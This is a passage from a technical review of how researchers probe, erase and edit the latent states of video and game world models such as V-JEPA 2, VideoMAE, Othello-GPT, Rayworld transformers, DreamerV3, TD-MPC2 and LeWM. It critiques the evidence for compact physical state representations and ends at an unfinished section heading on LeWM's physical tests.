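The team also argues that the models do not derive acceleration from velocity, because both become readable at the same depth. But in the clips used to test acceleration, every ball starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate for the same time. This makes a ball's final speed and the distance it covers both proportional to its acceleration, so a probe could predict acceleration from either.

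To count dimensions, the team trained a probe, removed its direction and repeated the process, much as INLP does. They found about 20 usable directions for plausibility in the zone and 40 to 50 for direction of motion. These counts probably overstate how many dimensions the variables need, for the same reason that INLP needed two rounds to remove one velocity in the example above. The LEACE paper reports that INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT without completely erasing part of speech, whereas LEACE needed to remove only 17. Direction of motion is described by just a sine and a cosine, so LEACE would have to remove at most two dimensions to prevent any linear probe from recovering them.

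Joseph and colleagues also steered V-JEPA 2 by editing its latents so that probes would decode every ball's direction of motion as 90°. They checked the result with a new probe trained on other videos. Without editing, the new probe's outputs were 82.9° from the target on average. Edits based on one to five of the original probes left errors above 50°, while edits based on 20 reduced the error to 11.9°. The paper's main text reports an error below 0.5° with all the probes, but this was probably measured with the same probes used to make the edit.

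The need for 20 probes may be due more to the probes than to the model. The team trained them on 240 videos with latents of 1,024 dimensions, so many sets of weights would have fitted equally well, and an edit along one probe's weights may barely affect another's output. A simpler edit would subtract the average latent for balls moving right from the average for balls moving up, and add the result to the latent being edited. Because a linear probe's average output equals its output on the average latent, adding this single vector should change any accurate linear probe's output from right to up. The team found that editing a ring-shaped pattern of direction-sensitive neurons had little effect, but that does not rule out other low-dimensional edits.

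The results therefore neither show that the models lack a compact state nor give evidence that they have one. A more direct test would erase direction with LEACE and measure whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error is still higher for impossible events than for possible ones. As a control, the test would also remove the same number of random directions.

### Steering plausibility with a concept vector

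In a smaller study from May 2026, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) aimed to confirm the Physics Emergence Zone, but the results give reasons to doubt how general it is. Alam trained plausibility probes on the 12 layers of VideoMAE-base, using 360 IntPhys videos. Accuracy was already 69.8% in the first layer, peaked at 70.1% in the sixth and fell to 62.1% in the eighth. Alam considers this consistent with the earlier finding, but there is no sharp transition. Alam also defines the zone as every layer within five percentage points of the best, which would include even the last layer, at 66.0%.

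The 70% may also be too high. When a probe was right less than half the time on the validation videos, Alam reversed its answers, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would be reported as 70% accurate. The study therefore cannot show that VideoMAE-base recognises impossible events in its first layer, but it does show that the abrupt rise in V-JEPA 2 does not occur in every video encoder, which fits Joseph and colleagues' own results for the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models.

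Alam's probes fell to near chance after two or three directions were removed, compared with about 20 in V-JEPA 2. The model, training set and starting accuracy all differ, so the comparison does not show which encoder represents plausibility more compactly. But the difference is another reason not to treat such counts as a fixed property of video models.

Alam then added a multiple of the probe's weight vector, called a concept activation vector, to every token in the sixth layer. A multiple of 5 raised the probe's estimated probability that a video was impossible to 1.0, and a multiple of −5 lowered it to 0.0. Alam concludes that the method steers the model's physical reasoning. But the probe that supplied the vector also judged the result. If $f$ is the average latent, $w$ the probe's weights and $\alpha$ the multiple,

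$$w^\top\!\left(f + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right) = w^\top f + \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert ,$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ always produces the desired answer, even for a probe trained on random labels.

Adding the vector after the sixth layer had no effect on the probe's answers, because the probe reads the sixth layer and a later change cannot reach it. Alam nevertheless takes this result as evidence that the zone ends there. Adding the vector in earlier layers did change the probe's answers, but Alam did not compare it with a random vector of the same length, so it is unclear whether the direction mattered. Showing that VideoMAE uses the concept would require an edit that changes the model's own output, such as its reconstruction of the missing patches.

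## Editing a latent state and comparing the result with an edited simulator

An edit is a stricter test than an ablation because it has to produce a specific correct prediction, not just damage the old one. Suppose a ball is at position 40 and moves 3 pixels per frame. A researcher moves it to 60 in the simulator, which then draws it at 63 in the next frame. The researcher also changes the model's latent to match a ball at 60 and has the model predict the next frame. If the predicted ball appears at 63, the edit has worked. If it appears at 43, the change did not affect the prediction, even if a probe now decodes the position as 60. Alam relied on a probe to judge the result, but this comparison uses the simulator's next frame instead.

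### Swapping values between two inputs

The general framework for such tests is causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple causal model, such as "next position equals position plus velocity", and checks whether changing a variable in it has the same effect as changing some part of the network. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from running the network on a second input.

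In the earlier latent with entries $p+v$ and $p-v$, a ball at 10 with velocity 2 gives (12, 8), and a ball at 50 with velocity 5 gives (55, 45). To give the first ball the second one's velocity, the latent has to become (15, 5). Swapping the first entry instead gives (55, 8), which represents a ball at 31.5 with velocity 23.5. The swap works only along the axis that encodes velocity, which here is the difference between the entries, $2v$. Replacing the first ball's difference of 4 with the second's 10, while keeping the sum at 20, gives (15, 5). Distributed alignment search learns such axes by adjusting a subspace of the latents until swaps within it produce the outputs that the causal model predicts.

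A search that optimises for successful swaps may find directions that can control the output but that the network does not use for its ordinary predictions. To avoid this, Brodjian and colleagues fit their editing methods only to unedited pairs of latents and simulator states, though they judge success in the same way.

### Boards inside Othello models

Much of the early work on such edits used Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared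 with 93% for an untrained copy.

To rule out memorisation, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. This model's error on the ordinary test games was only 0.02%. It therefore handled sequences it had never seen, although many of the boards in them can also arise from other openings.

A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was wrong at least 20% of the time, while an MLP probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. To edit a square, the team used the MLP probe's loss $\mathcal L$ for the desired board and repeatedly moved the activations $z$ downhill,

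$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z \mathcal L .$$

The researchers edited the model's latent state at the latest position in the sequence, from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. If the edited board allowed $N$ legal moves, they compared the model's top $N$ moves with the legal ones and counted both wrong and missing moves. The average fell from 2.68 errors without an edit to 0.12 with one. Each wrong move in the top $N$ also leaves out a legal one, so it counts as two errors, and an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move per 17 boards.

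On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is good evidence of combinatorial generalisation, because the model applied the rules to arrangements that cannot occur in training. However, an unreachable board can differ from a familiar one by a single disc, although Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe these boards as far from the training distribution.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because it was looking for the wrong variable. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let $m$ be 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let $\tau$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

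$$c = \tau m .$$

No weighted sum of $\tau$ and $m$ gives this product, but an MLP can compute it. "Mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's, so a linear probe for colour that works on black's turns gives the opposite answer on white's. A linear probe on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels mine, yours and empty, compared with 75% with black, white and empty. Encoding discs as mine or yours makes sense because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

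The discovery also simplified editing. Changing a disc's owner by adding one probe direction to each layer's activations reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc in the same way reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. In the second half of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts. Edits in that half still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board also affects the predictions there.

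Whether an edit works depends on the layer and the size of the model. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that edits have little effect in late layers and in shallow models, even though probes can read the board accurately there. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found that a transformer trained on a mixture of Othello variants with different rules uses largely the same board representation for several of them, so a probe trained on one variant can edit the board in another.

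### One transformer, several worlds

All of these models learned games in which edits can work. In October 2026, Brodjian and colleagues asked which properties of an environment make its state editable. They kept the transformer the same, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and changed what it had to predict. They used standard Othello and three simpler games.

| Game | Where a player may place a disc | Trapped discs change colour |
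|---|---|---|
| Standard | Where it traps opposing discs | Yes |
| Adjacent with flips | Next to a disc of the same colour | Yes, but about an eighth as often |
| Adjacent without flips | Next to a disc of the same colour | No |
| Standard without flips | Where it traps opposing discs | No |

Their other environment, Rayworld, resembles the ball on a screen. Two discs move at constant velocity across a flat area without colliding. An observer sends out 128 rays, and each returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing, so each frame is a row of 128 pixels. A more distant disc covers fewer rays, which is the main clue to its distance. In other versions the observer has only 16, 8 or 5 rays. An edit moves one disc to a random position without changing either disc's velocity, so the experiment tests whether position can be edited, but not velocity.

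Every model closed at least 99% of the gap between a constant guess and the best possible prediction, so poor prediction cannot explain a failed edit.

The team compared three editors. Pseudoinverse injection uses a linear probe $f(z) = Wz + b$. It makes the smallest change that moves the probe's reading to the target state $s^*$:

$$z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}\big(s^* - f(z)\big).$$

The pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ converts a desired change in the probe's output into a change in the latent, and $\alpha = 1$ makes the output equal to the target. In the latent $(p+v,\ p-v)$, the position probe has $W = (½, ½)$, and its pseudoinverse is (1, 1). A ball at position 40 with velocity 3 has the latent (43, 37). Editing its position to 60 adds 20 to both entries, which gives (63, 57) and leaves the velocity at 3.

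Gradient steering works as in the original Othello experiment and takes 100 steps downhill on an MLP probe's loss. The inverse map does not use a probe. It is a small network $g$ that learns from ordinary recordings to predict the latent from the simulator's state, and it overwrites the latent in one layer with

$$z^* = g(s^*).$$

### Scoring an edit

Let $x$ be the next frame in the unedited simulator and $x^*$ the next frame after the edit. The model predicts $\hat x$ before its latent changes and $\hat x^*$ afterwards. On the pixels where $x$ and $x^*$ differ, $d_{\text{new}}$ is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between $\hat x^*$ and $x^*$, and $d_{\text{old}}$ is the error between $\hat x^*$ and $x$. The two scores are

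$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}, \qquad \text{Edit Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat x^*, x^*)}{\text{RMSE}(\hat x, x^*)} .$$

The index runs from −1, when the prediction matches the unedited world, to +1, when it matches the edited world. Fidelity, which covers the whole frame, is 1 for a perfect result, 0 if the edit does not improve the prediction, and negative if the edit makes it worse.

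In a frame of ten pixels, suppose an edit should move a disc of brightness 0.8 from pixel 3 to pixel 7. After the edit, the model predicts 0.2 at pixel 3 and 0.6 at pixel 7. Both values are 0.2 from the edited frame and 0.6 from the unedited one, so the index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. If the original prediction matched the unedited frame exactly, fidelity is 0.75. If the edit also creates false spots of brightness 0.4 at two other pixels, the index stays at 0.5 but fidelity falls to 0.44. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and fidelity is at least 0.25.

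### Where probes can read but not steer

The next table shows how well linear probes read the state and how well each editor changed it. The probe score is $R^2$ for Rayworld and the share of a constant guess's errors that the probe avoids for Othello. Without an edit, the index is between −0.98 and −0.89 in every row.

| Environment | Probe on raw inputs | Probe on latents | Index: pseudoinverse | Index: gradient | Index: inverse map |
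|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent without flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard without flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.31 | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.33 | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.28 | 0.85 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

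In standard Othello, every editor works, and about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards. No editor works on the variant that keeps standard placement but removes flips, even though its boards are the easiest to decode. Without flips, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can therefore read the board perfectly from the list of moves or from an untrained network. The training games also contain no examples of what follows when a disc has the other colour, so training does not require the model to represent colour separately from the square, and the data do not determine the correct output after an edit.

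Adjacent placement without flips is more informative, because legal moves there still depend on who owns which disc. An inverse map fitted to all moments of the game together fails, but one fitted only to positions after 20 moves reaches +0.86. That second map also works after 18 or 22 moves, but fails after 19 or 21, when the other player is about to move. So this model does have a state that can be set, but the state's form depends on whose turn it is. The edited boards are all unreachable, because without flips the number of moves determines how many discs each colour has. Their being unreachable does not explain the failures, since the map fitted after 20 moves succeeds on the same boards.

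In Rayworld with 128 rays, pseudoinverse injection can make the linear probe output the new position exactly without moving the predicted disc. Its best setting reaches an index of only −0.10 and a fidelity of 0.04. In the ten-pixel example, deleting the disc would give an index of 0 and a fidelity of 0.29.

If a model stores the position twice but uses only one copy, a probe that reads the unused copy can decode the position perfectly, yet editing along it has no effect. To test for this kind of problem, the team measured how the average latent shifts when a disc moves, and edited along that direction instead. This would change both copies, but the index rose only to −0.02. The form of the input doesn't explain the difference from Othello either, because a Rayworld model that received each frame as a single symbol, as Othello-GPT receives moves, gave much the same results.

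The form of the target made more difference. The team divided the area into bins by how a disc looks to the observer, so positions that light up the same rays share a bin. These targets raised the gradient steering score on the 8-ray model from −0.07 to +0.59, while evenly spaced bins raised it only to between +0.35 and +0.39. The model therefore seems to represent where a disc appears in the observer's view rather than where it is in the world.

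### What the inverse map writes

The layers where edits succeed suggest that the inverse map's success in Rayworld has an explanation other than a simulator state that the probes missed. In standard Othello, the inverse map works only after layers 4 and 5. When the team prevented the last two layers from reading earlier moves, the model's loss barely rose, but doing the same from the fifth layer onwards clearly harmed performance. The Othello model thus appears to gather the board from the move history in its first half and compute the legal moves from it in its second half.

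Rayworld has no such stage. The inverse map starts to work after layer 3 and keeps working to the end. When the team passed each layer's latents straight to the output stage, a rough version of the next frame appeared after layer 3 and most of the final picture after layer 5. They conclude that the model shifts its recent frames and gradually refines a picture of the next one, and that the inverse map works by writing an approximation of this picture.

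One of their controls strongly supports this reading. They trained a network the same size as the inverse map to draw the next frame directly from the simulator's state, without the world model. Its frames scored an index of +0.61 and a fidelity of 0.66, almost the same as the inverse map's +0.59 and 0.66. The inverse map therefore shows that someone can control the model from outside with positions and velocities, but it is little evidence that the model itself computes with them, because the map may do that computation.

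For an upper reference point, the team used an interchange intervention. They ran the model on the complete history of the edited world and copied the resulting latent into the original run. The index reached +0.91, so the latents can hold the edited scene almost perfectly if the edit supplies everything that a real history would.

### Unpredictable viewpoints

Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern with causal states. They argue that in standard Othello, few summaries simpler than the board predict equally well. In Rayworld, the recent frames show most of what matters, so a model can predict well without forming a map of the scene. The theory suggests that adding possible inputs, such as viewpoints, could make Rayworld more editable, because this can force a model to keep more of the state.

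The test used a different viewpoint for each frame. In one version, the model had to fix its latent before it received the next viewpoint, then draw the frame from that latent alone. In another, it could use the whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

| Model | Index: pseudoinverse | Index: gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rays, fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 rays, changing viewpoint, one latent | +0.55 | +0.42 |
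| 8 rays, changing viewpoint, whole history | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 128 rays, fixed viewpoint | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 128 rays, changing viewpoint, one latent | +0.20 | +0.14 |

With 8 rays, both probe-based editors now succeed, and the gain disappears when the model has access to the whole history, as the team had predicted. With 128 rays, the gain is much smaller and neither editor succeeds. The successful model adds both a changing viewpoint and a single latent through which all information must pass, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Testing a model with a fixed viewpoint and the same bottleneck would show whether the bottleneck alone is enough for the editors to succeed.

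Every edit in the test changes the next frame, so the old and new positions belong to different causal states, and an accurate model must distinguish them even with a fixed viewpoint. But the theory does not specify how the model represents this difference. If the model simply stores its recent frames, a linear probe may not find a direction that moves a disc. Changing viewpoints probably help because it is hard to draw the scene from a new viewpoint using stored frames, which favours a latent organised by position.

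### Edits that last for many steps

All these scores are for a single prediction. In Rayworld, one edit with the inverse map gave an index of +0.61 on the next frame in a sample of 32 cases, but −0.63 on the frame after that. A transformer rereads its whole history at each step, and the earlier frames still show the disc on its old path. The team could make an edit last by also rewriting the history. They calculated where the moved disc would have been in each earlier frame and had the model generate those frames again. This method relies on motion that is easy to run backwards, and the rewritten frames drift from the correct ones.

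A recurrent model carries a latent from step to step, so a single edit has a better chance of lasting. Liu and Chen tested this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (August 2026), using two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. Their recurrent model has a latent of 192 numbers. In half of its training sequences, one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity changed abruptly at some point.

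The team first recorded how such a change alters the latent. For 1,024 cases, they ran the model with and without the change and subtracted one latent from the other. They then found the $r$ directions that best summarise these differences and collected them in a matrix $U_r$. A linear formula predicts the coefficients $c$ from the current state and the requested change in velocity. The edit is

$$z^* = z + U_r\, c .$$

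The team applied the edit once, let the model run for 12 steps without further observations, and compared the result with the simulator's edited trajectory. A case passed only if the edited velocity, the other variables, the whole trajectory and its physical consistency all stayed within fixed tolerances. A model passed only if at least 80% of its cases passed, both with and without collisions.

One or two directions were not enough, but four were. The team then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained models.

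| New model | Cases passed, no collisions | Cases passed, with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models passed, enough to meet the criterion the team had set in advance. The pass rates should be read with some caution, because the tolerance for the edited velocity was about 0.14 to 0.19, larger than two of the three edit sizes (0.066, 0.132 and 0.264). A model could therefore ignore either of the two smaller edits and still pass that part of the test. The controls are better evidence that the edits are selective. Random changes of the same size failed in all three models, and edits meant for the other disc or another moment did not produce the intended result either.

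The same four directions also worked when the team changed both velocity components of one disc, although they had fitted the directions and the formula only to changes in one component. In models whose training included only single changes, a median of 90% of these cases passed, compared with 97% when the team instead showed the model the changed velocity as an observation. Both the edit and the model therefore show modest combinatorial generalisation.

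We would expect four directions to suffice, since two discs have four velocity components in total and small changes often have roughly additive effects. This does not mean that the model stores velocity separately as four numbers. Liu and Chen estimated that after one step, only about 2 to 3% of an edit's effect remained within the four directions, and the rest had spread through the latent. They therefore call the directions an entry point for edits rather than a compact state.

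This edit is also easier than one in Rayworld, because the model receives positions and velocities as numbers rather than inferring them from images. The result shows that one edit can redirect a whole rollout, including later collisions, in a model trained on similar changes.

Edits to position were inconclusive. Liu and Chen shifted a disc by up to 0.20 units, and the edited rollouts passed, but so did rollouts with random changes or no edit. The usual tolerances allow an error of roughly 0.22 to 0.27 units in a disc's position, so if they applied here, a rollout could pass without reflecting even the largest shift. Larger shifts would be needed to find out whether position is editable in this model.

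## Comparing latent predictions with what the environment does next

A latent can be accurate at first and become inaccurate as the model predicts further ahead. Suppose an encoder captures a ball's position and velocity perfectly, but the learned dynamics reduce the velocity by 5% at every step. Probing the encoded latents would not reveal this error. Yet if the ball moves at 3 pixels per frame, the predicted ball travels 47 pixels in 30 frames, while the real one travels 90. To detect the error, a researcher has to compare the predicted latents with those the encoder later computes from the real observations.

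### A definition of a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a definition on this comparison. They write $r(s) = h(g(s))$ for the latent that results from drawing state $s$ and encoding the picture, with enough history where one picture is not sufficient. A latent world model is faithful if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)),$$

and if different states always have different latents. The equation requires that predicting in latent space give the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding it.

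The latent does not have to use physical coordinates. With the earlier latent $(p+v,\ p-v)$, a ball at 40 with velocity 3 has the latent (43, 37). One frame later the ball is at 43, and its latent is (46, 40). Dynamics that map every latent $(u, w)$ to $(1.5u - 0.5w,\ 0.5u + 0.5w)$ predict this step correctly for any ball.

To measure how far a model departs from the equation, the team introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC). They run the model for $H$ steps from the start of each test episode $e$, using the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent $\hat z$ with the encoded one $z$. Their formula averages the $R^2$ of the latent's entries, weighted by variance, which is the same as

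$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded latent, and a perfect rollout scores 100%.

Collapsed latents can score well. If the encoder keeps the ball's colour but discards its position and velocity, a model that copies its latent forward has an LRC of 100% at every horizon. Partial collapse is harder to notice. If colour makes up 99% of the variance and position 1%, a model that copies the colour and predicts the average position still scores 99%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes for every state variable.

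*world2vec* (2026) adopts LRC and adds a label-free check of whether a predicted latent lies closest to the latent of the correct future observation. The colour-only encoder would fail this check because it maps every frame of a red ball to the same latent.

### Damaging a perfect model

Before testing learned models, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried the measures on CartPole, a task in which a cart slides along a rail to swing up a hinged pole and keep it upright. At each decision, their planner tried 50 random action sequences in the true simulator and carried out the first action of the best one. They then added increasing amounts of noise.

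| Where the noise went | Probes | LRC over 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions, with the true state as latent | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Transitions, with the state in nonlinear coordinates | MLP perfect, linear poor even without noise | Falls | Falls |
| Encoder, with exact transitions | Still good | Collapses | Can stay high |

The probes did not detect the faulty dynamics at all. However, the last row shows a limit of LRC. Encoder errors alone can produce a low score, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor control. If the encoder's estimate of a ball's speed is off by 0.1 pixels per frame, the predicted position is off by 3 pixels after 30 frames, but a controller that receives a new observation after every action can correct for the error.

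### Three models on three control tasks

The main experiment covers CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright) and Reacher (bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 predict rewards and learn a controller along with the model, but only DreamerV3 reconstructs its input. LeWM learns from recordings, without rewards, to predict its next latent. Like LeJEPA, it avoids collapse by keeping its latents close to Gaussian. A separate planner uses the trained model.

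For each task, the team trained four copies of each model from the simulator's true state and four from images. They also recorded 1,000 test episodes of random actions per task, including bursts of strong force.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards when trained on images, even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. Positions were easy to decode, with errors of 0 to 7% of the shuffled control's in most conditions. Velocity errors were mostly 3 to 22% of the control's, and were consistently higher for models trained on images. The next table gives results for CartPole, where models trained on states had velocity errors below 3%.

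| Model | Input | LRC over 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Images and true velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images and true velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWM | Three images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
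| LeWM | Three images and true velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |

Two versions of TD-MPC2 earned similar rewards despite very different LRCs, so reward alone is a poor guide to LRC. The version trained on true states earned 878 points and had an LRC of 83.4% over 30 steps. The version that received one image and the true velocities earned 865 points, with an LRC of only 5.0%.

Each model's score depends on its own latent space, which has 512 numbers in TD-MPC2 and 1,536 in DreamerV3. A low LRC could therefore reflect details unrelated to the pole. To check this, the team decoded physical states from the predicted latents. For models trained on images, the decoded pole angle diverged from the true path within 30 control steps in all three families. The paper equates 30 steps with 0.6 simulated seconds in one place and 0.3 in another. The decoded angles support the view that the scores reflect physical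 prediction errors, although probes fitted to encoded latents may decode predicted ones inaccurately.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That conclusion is too strong for LeWM trained on CartPole's true states, a version the team adapted themselves. Its LRC was 99.9% over 30 steps and its velocity error was 0.7%, so by both measures it came close to modelling the dynamics faithfully. It also earned a reward of 757. The conclusion fits the models trained on images much better.

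### Missing velocities and awkward coordinates

The rows with true velocities come from an experiment on why images cause problems for the models. Each model received the velocities while encoding its observations, but not during the rollout. This greatly improved TD-MPC2's predictions and removed most of LeWM's remaining error. The paper reports no effect on DreamerV3, although that model's LRC over ten steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. One possible reason is that the velocities reach the part of DreamerV3 that encodes observations but not the part that predicts without observations.

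Better velocities raised LeWM's reward only from 151 to 178, far below the 757 it earned from true states. Given one image and true velocities, it reached an LRC of 94.4% over 30 steps but earned only 195. The team points out that a swing-up takes longer than 30 steps. Small differences in LRC may also matter more than they seem to, because 94.4% leaves 5.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.1% for the state-trained model.

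In another experiment, the models received the true state after up to three layers of a fixed, invertible function had scrambled it. The scrambling lost no information, but LeWM solved CartPole only with zero layers or one, and LRC fell along with reward. LeWM's position error was about 0.5% with one layer, where it succeeded, and just over 1.5% with two, where it failed, a difference that looks negligible in a probe's score.

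This rules out missing information as the only cause of failure. It also fits the identifiability theory, whose assumptions CartPole violates. But the team used only one random scrambling function at each depth, so the exact point of failure may be specific to those functions.

### Does a controller need a faithful model?

A model used for control may discard whatever its task does not need. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) argues that a model with limited capacity needs only to produce the same updates to an agent's value estimates as the real environment would. For example, if the reward depends only on when a ball reaches the right edge of the screen, the model can ignore the ball's height.

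This is a good argument against requiring distinct states to have distinct latents, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do because they want a model that can serve any task in the same environment. It justifies a low LRC less well, since a model that drops the ball's height no longer has to predict it. A pole's velocity also matters for balancing the pole. Still, two different latents can lead to the same value, so a predicted latent may miss its target without harming control.

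The agent's knowledge of the dynamics may also sit outside the dynamics model. An agent's estimate $Q$ of an action's worth depends on where the action leads:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,R(s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $V$ the value of the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. If an action can lead to two states worth 10 and 4 in total, and the agent values the action at 7, the implied probability of each is one half. With three possible next states, many probabilities fit one value, and further goals narrow them down.

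In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) used this relation to extract a model of the Reacher environment from the values of an agent trained on four goals. The goals concerned only position, yet the model was accurate enough to train near-optimal policies for reaching particular angular velocities. The value networks of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 might contain similar knowledge. However, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained them on one task at a time, and the values for a single task can be consistent with more than one model of the dynamics.

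The choice of test data is a more serious problem for the comparison. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn largely from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, so episodes of random actions are partly out of distribution for them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found a related effect in MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model. MuZero's value predictions were less accurate for action sequences that its policy was unlikely to choose. LeWM had an advantage because half of its training episodes came from the same random policy as the test episodes. Its much higher LRC from images is therefore weak evidence that its training objective is better.

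DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 scored at least 95% over ten steps on the same kind of episodes when they trained on states, so the shift in actions cannot easily explain the whole gap between training on images and training on states. Measuring LRC on each agent's own behaviour as well would show how much of the failure remains on familiar data.

Familiar data alone would not be enough either, because a planner considers actions that skilled behaviour rarely includes. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a simple bound. Let $D(u)$ be the true final distance from the goal under plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ the predicted distance. If the planner picks the plan $\hat u$ with the smallest predicted distance, and $u^*$ is truly the best, then

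$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \le 2\max_u \big|\hat D(u) - D(u)\big| .$$

If every prediction is within 2 units of the truth, for example, a plan that ends 14 units from the goal can look as good as one that ends 10 units away, but a plan that ends more than 14 units away cannot.

In tests on Push-T and a navigation task, prediction loss on held-out expert data had a rank correlation of only 0.024 with control success, while the $R^2$ of rollouts on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. These figures come from about a dozen training runs, and choosing models by this $R^2$ did not beat choosing them by success. The correlations suggest that LRC would be most informative on the actions a planner considers, which neither random nor expert episodes fully cover.

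### Prediction targets decide what becomes readable

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's training determines which physical quantities its latents contain. In their simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and contact stiffness vary between episodes but don't affect its appearance. All models learned to predict future latents, and some also learned to predict the finger's motion or readings from a touch sensor. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes during contact.

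| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Stiffness was linearly readable from the latents of a model that had to predict touch from images, but not from those of a model that received touch readings without having to predict them. A network trained directly to estimate stiffness from the full set of inputs reached 0.78, so the inputs did contain information about stiffness.

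Tan and colleagues explain that a predictor trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible futures, so knowing a hidden quantity improves its predictions only if that quantity shifts the average. Stiffness hardly affects the object's path, but it changes the peak force on the finger.

Predicting further ahead can help latents encode velocity, because small differences in speed become large differences in position. Two balls whose speeds differ by 1 pixel per frame are 1 pixel further apart after one frame, but 16 pixels further apart after sixteen. In one setting, models that predicted only the next latent had a velocity $R^2$ of 0.30. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised it to 0.64, while using three separate next-step predictions with the same total weight raised it only to 0.39. LeWM trains on next-step predictions alone, which may be part of the reason its latents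 encode velocity poorly.

Training can make information harder to recover from a network than it was before training. On recordings of a real robot arm, probes could read the current force from an untrained encoder with an $R^2$ of 0.91. After training with force as an input but not a target, the $R^2$ on new tasks was −0.16. It was 0.88 when force was also a target.

PokeWorld also includes a clear case of a model that represents the state correctly but predicts its evolution wrongly. In one model with extra targets designed to expose the hidden quantities, a linear probe read the drag on freely gliding objects almost perfectly, yet the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag. In another model, drag was harder to read, but the predicted glides shortened as drag increased, at 1.04 times the correct rate.

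### LeWM's physical tests

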